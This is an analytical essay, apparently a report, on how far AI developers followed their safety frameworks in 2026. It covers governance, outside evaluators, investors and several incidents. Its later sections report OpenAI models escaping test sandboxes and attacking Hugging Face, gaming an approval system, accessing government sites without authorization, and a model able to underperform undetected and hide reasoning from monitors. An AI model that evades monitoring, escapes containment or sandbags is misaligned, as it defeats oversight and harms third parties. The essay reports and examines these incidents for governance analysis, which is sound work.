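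OpenAI created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, in its first framework in December 2023. The group can recommend anything from approving a release to strengthening the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted that OpenAI did not name the group's members in its 2025 framework, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how independent they are.

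The Head of Preparedness leads the technical work behind the framework and sits in OpenAI's safety systems department. When the post was vacant in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a salary of $555,000 plus equity, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned applicants that the job would be stressful. The salary suggests that OpenAI wanted a strong candidate, but it is little help in judging whether that person could stop a launch.

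OpenAI has said that some of its expert testers felt an update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly before its release in April 2025. The company released it anyway because trials with users had gone well, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI later said the release was the wrong decision. Flattery is not one of the catastrophic risks in OpenAI's framework, but the episode suggests that executives treated the testers' concerns as one consideration among several.

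### Evaluators who need an invitation

Outside evaluators need access to unreleased models, which only the developers can give. In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio. METR's policy has been to refuse payment from developers for its evaluations, so the pressure cannot come only from fees. Paying evaluators from other sources would help, but they would still depend on developers for access.

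The UK's AI Security Institute shares this problem even though the British government funds it. By 2025 it had more than a hundred technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it had no legal power to make a developer hand over a model for testing.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests what might reduce the pressure. Factories there had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the regulator to change this for about half of several hundred factories, chosen at random. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and independent staff repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were made together, it isn't clear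 how much assigning the auditors contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring whether a model deceives its developer. Still, the experiment is decent evidence for the proposal that California, rather than the developers, should choose the auditors.

California has also started to create credentials for auditors. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Random Lengths News reports that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both. His expert advisers proposed a licensing scheme under which the state could revoke the licence of an organization that lost its independence or expertise.

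A licence that the state can revoke would make these auditors more like doctors and accountants, but it would not be enough by itself. Arthur Andersen's accountants were licensed when they approved Enron's accounts, but Enron had chosen them and was paying them large fees. The two California laws also concern people who assess AI systems from outside, so a developer's own staff would still need no credential to decide on a launch.

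Some evaluators now work inside the developers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called this a real step but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

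On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

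These arrangements are voluntary, but they came after a summer of serious incidents, when both companies badly needed credible outsiders to vouch for them. Who will pay evaluators in the long run is unresolved. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

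### Closed teams and lost jobs

Few developers have said what share of their resources goes to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Former insiders said the following year that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. In October it closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI.

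In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and its safety teams were to report to a new vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. At the end of that month, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, according to a Financial Times report covered in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies disbanding the team but does not dispute that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks, and it says they all report to its head of safety.

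The team's leadership had been unstable from early on. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning, and his successor stepped down in April 2025. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026, led the team for about five months, then moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves. People in a profession also change jobs, but a hospital that loses its head of infection control usually appoints a replacement.

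Spreading safety work across a company can be a good sign. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the July reorganization in similar terms, saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. But surgeons scrub their own hands, and hospitals still employ infection control staff who check whether they do and who do not report to them. OpenAI's safety teams now report to an executive who also runs research. The arrangement might work, but it makes it harder for safety staff to contradict the people building the models.

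Most of the public evidence about closures and departures concerns OpenAI, which reporters follow especially closely, so it is a poor guide to the whole industry. Anthropic has also lost people over safety. CNBC reports that researchers left the company before September 2026 and spoke publicly about the existential threats AI poses.

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

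OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

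Outsiders can't tell who is right. If a hospital accuses a doctor of serious misconduct, a medical regulator can investigate, hold a hearing and decide whether she may keep practising. The three researchers could only write to OpenAI's own board and safety committees. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to officials and to responsible people inside the company, but not to private evaluators such as METR. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. If he is right, the dismissals could discourage employees from contacting evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

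Anthropic's written policies give its staff more protection. Employees can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff with regular clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports and see what the company left out of the published versions. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. But Anthropic could withdraw its protections, since they are company policy.

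For now, the best protection for safety researchers may be that other employers want them. Leike joined Anthropic less than a month after he left OpenAI. A researcher who can easily find another job can risk refusing an employer's request. This protection would disappear if developers started to avoid hiring people who had spoken out.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of several AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to pace AI development. It had 1,386 signatures. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Wang guessed the signers made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Even if she was off by half, it's unusual for so many people in an industry to ask the government to slow down their own work.

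The letter is good evidence that a sizeable minority of staff hold some norm of restraint. It also suggests that their companies had not internalized one, because employees would have had little reason to petition for restraint that was already automatic.

However, the letter doesn't show that staff hold a stricter norm than their executives. The signers asked the government to act, and Anthropic and OpenAI also say they would prefer a slowdown that applies to everyone. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace. Staff and executives may well share the same norm, which is to hold back if other developers do. A signer who thought her employer should hold back regardless of its rivals would have had reason to write to her employer as well.

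In 2018, several thousand Google employees demanded that the company withdraw from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract. Objecting to a particular decision by their own employer, and in some cases resigning over it, is closer to how members of a profession behave when they refuse an order, and it is stronger evidence of conviction than signing a letter to the government.

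### Are the safety offices for show?

A sceptic could argue that safety officers and advisory groups exist mainly to reassure outsiders. The sociologist Lauren Edelman made a version of this argument in her research on American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many created equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which looked like compliance whether or not they changed how managers treated people. Judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence that an employer treated its staff fairly.

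Edelman goes beyond decoupling and argues that employers' symbolic gestures influenced what the law required of them. Legislators similarly built SB 53 on frameworks that developers had already designed. A court might one day accept the existence of a safety advisory group as proof of reasonable care without asking whether executives followed its advice.

Offices of this kind sometimes help. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared the diversity programmes of 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the number of women and black people in management. The broadest gains came where employers had made particular people or committees responsible for progress. This raises the question of who at OpenAI is now responsible for preparedness as a whole, since several senior people share the Preparedness team's work.

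The best answer to the sceptic would be a recorded case in which safety staff blocked a launch that executives wanted. As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have published one. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August after finding critical cyber capabilities, but TNW notes that the company had not said who made the decision. It is also unclear whether safety staff or executives decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

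It would be surprising if a company had no such case after so many launches under so much commercial pressure, though this is possible if its executives always listen. Qualified persons in medicine factories sometimes refuse to certify a batch, and the manufacturer has to keep records that government inspectors can read. AI developers could similarly record what their safety staff recommended before each launch and what the executives then decided, and let the embedded evaluators see those records.

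## What investors, customers and insurers expect

Safety staff can advise against a launch, but they need executives to listen. Investors, large customers and insurers have more leverage because they control money that developers want. If they refused to deal with a developer that ignored its own safety framework, executives would have a commercial reason to follow it.

That would be calculated compliance, but it would show that people outside the industry had come to expect a framework, much as banks expect borrowers to insure their houses and write this into the mortgage contract. An expectation about AI safety could also appear in several kinds of document, in a strong or a weak form.

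| Document | Strong sign | Weak sign |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract or tender | The buyer can cancel if the developer breaks its framework | The buyer asks for a system card or a security certificate |
| Loan or investment agreement | Weakening the framework counts as a breach | The investor asks about safety before investing |
| Prospectus | The company tells investors that breaking its framework would cost it customers | The company lists an AI catastrophe among many other risks |
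| Insurance policy | The premium depends on an audit of the safeguards | The policy excludes all harm from AI |
| Shareholder resolution | A majority votes to require a framework | A minority asks for a report |

Contracts, loan agreements and insurance policies are mostly private, so outsiders could easily miss strong signs of safety norms in them. A prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, is easier to study. Anthropic published one in October 2026, ahead of its main rival, OpenAI.

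### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 to list risks to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its risks in 38 pages when it sold shares in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that deciding whether a model is safe to release takes judgement, and that it might fail to spot a capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

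These warnings are weaker evidence than they look, because investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of the filing that Reuters reporters saw in September. In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear, but said it believed that "the market will reward it". The draft did not give the amount Anthropic spends on safety research. Earlier that month, the company had said that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July.

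Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves frequent, overlapping releases. This gives investors a reason to dislike delays. Zvi concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow down unless the whole industry did. If Anthropic had thought investors would pay more for a company that holds models back, it would have had reason to emphasize its willingness to do so. It did disclose that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026).

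One listed risk is that another developer's accident could damage Anthropic by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation. The same worry led American nuclear operators to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). AI developers have not set up a comparable body, although they have more reason to now that they are telling shareholders about the danger.

OpenAI filed its IPO paperwork confidentially in June, according to *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (The Paypers, 2026). When Anthropic's prospectus appeared in October, the public therefore had no OpenAI prospectus to compare it with.

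### What shareholders can demand

Anthropic's new shareholders have little power over its safety policy. The company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that the public would have to trust the founders to do the right thing. But this arrangement also stops shareholders from forcing the founders to release a model early. The founders of Alphabet and Meta also control most of the votes at their companies, so a safety resolution could not pass at any of the three without the founders' support.

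A resolution can still show what other shareholders want. About 37% of the votes at Apple's 2024 annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. A similar vote on frontier safety frameworks would be useful evidence of what investors expect, particularly if large pension funds and asset managers supported the proposal.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the company has wide leeway in measuring public benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, thought the real test would come when serving the public became costly.

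Professional investors consider how a developer is governed. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), a research company that serves investors, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5. The open questions included whether the founders would keep control and whether the trust would keep its status. Investors care about both for ordinary financial reasons, so the score is only indirect evidence that they have expectations about safety.

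### Insurers

Developers could have a strong reason to follow their safety frameworks if insurers charged lower premiums to those with good safeguards. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that an AI catastrophe could do so much damage that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. It also told investors that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

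Some insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI more generally. In November 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking permission from American regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If an insurer excludes all AI claims, a business gets no better coverage by choosing a more careful developer.

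Insurance that depends on an audit would be better evidence, and a small market for it has appeared. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents and offers insurance to companies that pass an audit against it. Most of these companies sell or use agents, and they are likely to worry more about leaked data and false answers than about models helping someone make a weapon.

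Insurers usually base premiums on past losses, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. A flaw in one popular model could also lead thousands of customers to claim at once. Nuclear power posed a similar problem, and Congress responded in 1957 by limiting how much operators could owe after an accident. Ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later gave the industry's mutual insurer a basis for premiums. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 might provide a similar basis for AI, if insurers are allowed to see them.

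### Business customers

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safety, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand.

Anthropic's sales are consistent with this. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 the year before. That period includes the two months after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. But many customers buy Claude because it writes good code, and would probably have stayed with a less careful company that sold an equally good model.

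Customers have more reason to pay for a model that is easy to control than for one whose developer follows a safety framework. A bank suffers directly if its AI model leaks data or ignores instructions, so it will pay for one that doesn't. If a terrorist uses the same model to make a biological weapon, the bank suffers no more than anyone else. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls mostly on people outside the transaction. Customers therefore have only a weak incentive to demand tests for catastrophic risks, even if they think the tests are important.

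Large companies commonly ask software suppliers for certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover how a supplier protects information. In December 2025 the White House budget office went a little further and told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as model cards. It wanted agencies to check that the models were truthful and politically neutral, so a developer could satisfy the request without setting any capability thresholds.

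### Valuations after the summer's incidents

OpenAI's reported value rose after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March, and by late September Bloomberg was reporting that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion. If investors expected developers to test models carefully, the company's value should have fallen after the attack.

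OpenAI did not get those terms. On 6 November it received the first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Two investors cited in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* said it had initially sought $1.5 trillion. Depending on which starting figure is right, OpenAI accepted a valuation 11% or 17% lower than it wanted.

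Hindustan Times attributes the change in mood to heavy spending on infrastructure and to fears that the midterm elections would make data centres harder to build, so the cut may not have been a penalty for the incidents. The fear about data centres is a fear that AI development would slow down, which is nearly the opposite of a demand for caution.

Anthropic's valuation can be compared only roughly with OpenAI's, because Anthropic's figures are buyers' estimates and OpenAI's is an asking price. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, buyers were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, at least 35% below the earlier maximum. Anthropic's known incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, so if investors penalized unsafe conduct, OpenAI's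 value should have fallen further.

Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and ended the day 17% higher, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Warnings about human extinction clearly did not deter enough buyers to spoil the sale. The Tech Portal calculates that at $83 Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and $1.5 trillion including shares it may have to issue later. This difference is larger than the cut in OpenAI's valuation. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) points out that nobody has confirmed that OpenAI's March and November figures use the same method.

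Revenue kept growing at both companies in the third quarter, when most of the incidents became public. Anthropic's rose 47% over the previous quarter, to $16.96 billion. OpenAI's rose about 50%, to $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC. OpenAI had the worse incident but grew at about the same rate. However, it also released GPT-6 Astra in September, and business customers on annual contracts could not have left quickly.

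Growth this fast could hide a substantial penalty for poor safety. Suppose that without the incidents OpenAI's value would have risen 55% between March and November, from $852 billion to about $1.32 trillion. If investors paid 5% less because of the incidents, the value would be about $1.25 trillion, the reported figure. The incidents would have cost OpenAI more than $65 billion in value, but an outsider would see only 47% growth.

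The same problem affects the evidence on Anthropic's pledge to pause. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) compares the pledge's history with the company's valuations. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion on 12 February, shortly before it dropped the pledge, and at $965 billion on 28 May. Its quarterly revenue also grew about two and a half times between the first and second quarters, so investors could have been paying for that growth. They evidently did not treat the pledge as a condition of investing, but they may have placed some value on it.

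Economists normally look for a penalty by comparing a company's share price with the rest of the market in the days after an incident. They could not do this for OpenAI or Anthropic in July because neither had publicly traded shares. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its next serious incident will be a better test. Even then, a fall in the price might only mean that investors expected lawsuits and new regulations.

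### The Pentagon's demand

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to remove limits on how it could use Claude. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the department insisted that suppliers let it use their technology for any lawful purpose.

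Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considered using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Amodei still refused to remove the limits. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and ordered military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

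OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI said its contract also protected against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the department's wording about all lawful purposes. Anthropic's refusal therefore immediately gave a competitor an opening, as developers say will happen if they hold back alone.

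Anthropic sued in March and won a temporary injunction that month. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing it, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026) advised contractors that the government must normally give them notice and a chance to respond before it excludes them. That advice helps a supplier that has angered the government, but it does not include checking whether an AI developer follows its safety framework.

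Nolan reports that, in a separate case about a different rule, a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld a designation in September and that Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider.

The contract was worth at most 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, so the direct cost of refusing was modest. But in February Anthropic could not know how many military contractors would obey Hegseth's order, or whether a court would block it. The company later warned investors that the dispute might significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. Refusing may also have won Anthropic some goodwill among consumers, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days.

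Anthropic took a serious commercial risk, including the possible loss of a major customer, to keep its limits on what customers may do with its models. This is fairly good evidence that its leaders believed in those limits, but they were not capability thresholds. Only three days before Trump's order, Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without the pledge to pause. Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by keeping that pledge.

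### Is a framework a condition of business?

On the public evidence, investors and customers treat a safety framework as at most an advantage for a developer. Anthropic raised $65 billion three months after weakening its framework. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold $75 billion of shares in June, although reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had given xAI a D for safety the previous December. SpaceX's rocket launches and satellite network gave investors other reasons to buy, but they were evidently willing to own a developer with poor safety grades.

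Investors and customers seem to have some interest in safety. PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance, and Amodei thinks customers want models they can control. Developers may also give large customers private assurances, and those customers may rely on them. But none of this requires a developer to test for catastrophic risks or hold back a model that fails.

The norm could exist even if customers don't ask for written assurances, because a company buying an AI model may simply assume that a large developer has tested it. From outside, this would look the same as not caring. Business customers learned in the summer of 2026 that the leading developers had lost control of models during tests. If they had been taking careful testing for granted, some should ask for written assurances when they renew their contracts in 2027.

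## What developers did when keeping to a framework was costly

In the second half of 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training and held models back. A customer who receives written assurances from a developer in 2027 can compare them with what the developers did in those months.

These are hard cases, in which keeping to the framework costs the developer time, money or position. Unlike easy cases, they can separate conviction from calculation, but only if the developer had a real choice. Five questions help to establish that:

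- What did the framework in force require?
- What would compliance cost?
- Did outsiders already know about the problem?
- What did the developer do, and when?
- Did it give the framework as its reason?

It matters whether outsiders knew about the failure, because a public failure gives even a purely self-interested company a reason to act. Citing the framework proves little about a developer's convictions, because people often follow internalized norms without citing them, as surgeons do when they scrub. But a citation lets outsiders check the decision against a written rule, which they can't do if the company says only that a model fell short of its standards.

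### The Hugging Face incident

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High in cybersecurity. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office describes hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

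The Preparedness Framework may have contributed to the danger. It tells staff to measure a dangerous capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. This is sensible, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals, but it means testing a capable model with some of its safeguards removed. OpenAI also requires security controls during development for models at the High level in cybersecurity, and safeguards against misalignment when it deploys such a model internally at large scale. Whether a test with hundreds of agents counts as large-scale deployment is debatable.

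Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Stopping to investigate would have delayed testing, and the public did not know about the problem. A biology laboratory that found a pathogen outside its container would normally stop work until it knew how the pathogen had got out. OpenAI carried on, so it had apparently not internalized a comparable norm for testing models. It may have missed some of the signs because it did not yet monitor every run in which models used tools.

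However, OpenAI did stop in at least one other case. On 20 July, it described a model, built to work for long periods, that had learned the blind spots of an approval system and worked around them. OpenAI had paused internal deployment because of such incidents and rebuilt the safeguards. No outsider seems to have known about the problem. The pause is modest evidence that some teams at OpenAI already treated misbehaviour as a reason to stop.

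OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. It then brought in the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. The warning signs had appeared weeks before the attack, so the assignment excluded most of the period in which OpenAI could have prevented it. To its credit, OpenAI made those signs public in its own report.

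### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research environments where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns, although the company had already paused the internal deployment described in July.

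OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Neither the framework nor California's law required OpenAI to pause training after an accident in testing, and OpenAI described its new approach as going beyond the framework. But the failure was already public, and another company had been the victim. A company acting only out of self-interest would also have had good reasons to pause, if only to prevent the next test from harming someone else.

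### Astra and the word "halt"

Astra tested OpenAI's framework more directly. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in the model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No one outside OpenAI seems to have known the test results. OpenAI cited its framework, tightened security, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer applying an if-then commitment.

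But if a model is Critical in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development", not just slow down, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it had not finished the update when Astra reached it.

OpenAI never announced a complete halt. By 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. On 1 September OpenAI declared in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

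OpenAI can defend this under the text of its framework. The duty to halt applies once a model is Critical, and in August OpenAI had only failed to rule that out. The duty also ends once OpenAI has specified a sufficient standard, and the controls it announced on 7 August could count as one. The objection is that this reading leaves the duty without effect, since OpenAI recognized that the condition applied and declared it satisfied on the same day. A developer that took the norm of holding back for granted would probably have treated a likely Critical model as Critical until it could rule that out. Anthropic did roughly that in 2025 when it switched on the stronger protections for Claude Opus 4.

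OpenAI published some evidence for its judgement. When tested with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model was given very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests and decided what result was good enough.

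OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. If testing shows that a Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the framework requires the case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI said that the problem appeared mainly when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI disclosed this serious weakness on the day of the launch, when omitting it would have been easier, but did not delay the launch over it.

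OpenAI accepted some commercial cost by initially limiting Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Around 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization.

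OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws these tests exposed and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

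No outsider appears to have confirmed that the repairs were sufficient before training resumed. On 22 October METR and Redwood described several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

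OpenAI announced that training had resumed on 23 October, 22 days after the fact. For those three weeks, anyone relying on its September statement could reasonably have thought that training was still paused. OpenAI kept its word, since it had only promised to be confident before it resumed, but a pause is less useful to outsiders if they don't know when it ends.

The September escape did little apparent harm, and nothing suggests that anyone outside OpenAI had noticed it. OpenAI still stopped training its best models, whereas earlier in the summer it had continued despite similar signs. Its conduct had clearly changed, but by September it was also under close scrutiny and must have expected that a concealed escape would eventually become public.

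On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont writes that researchers at the company had voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks. She said OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

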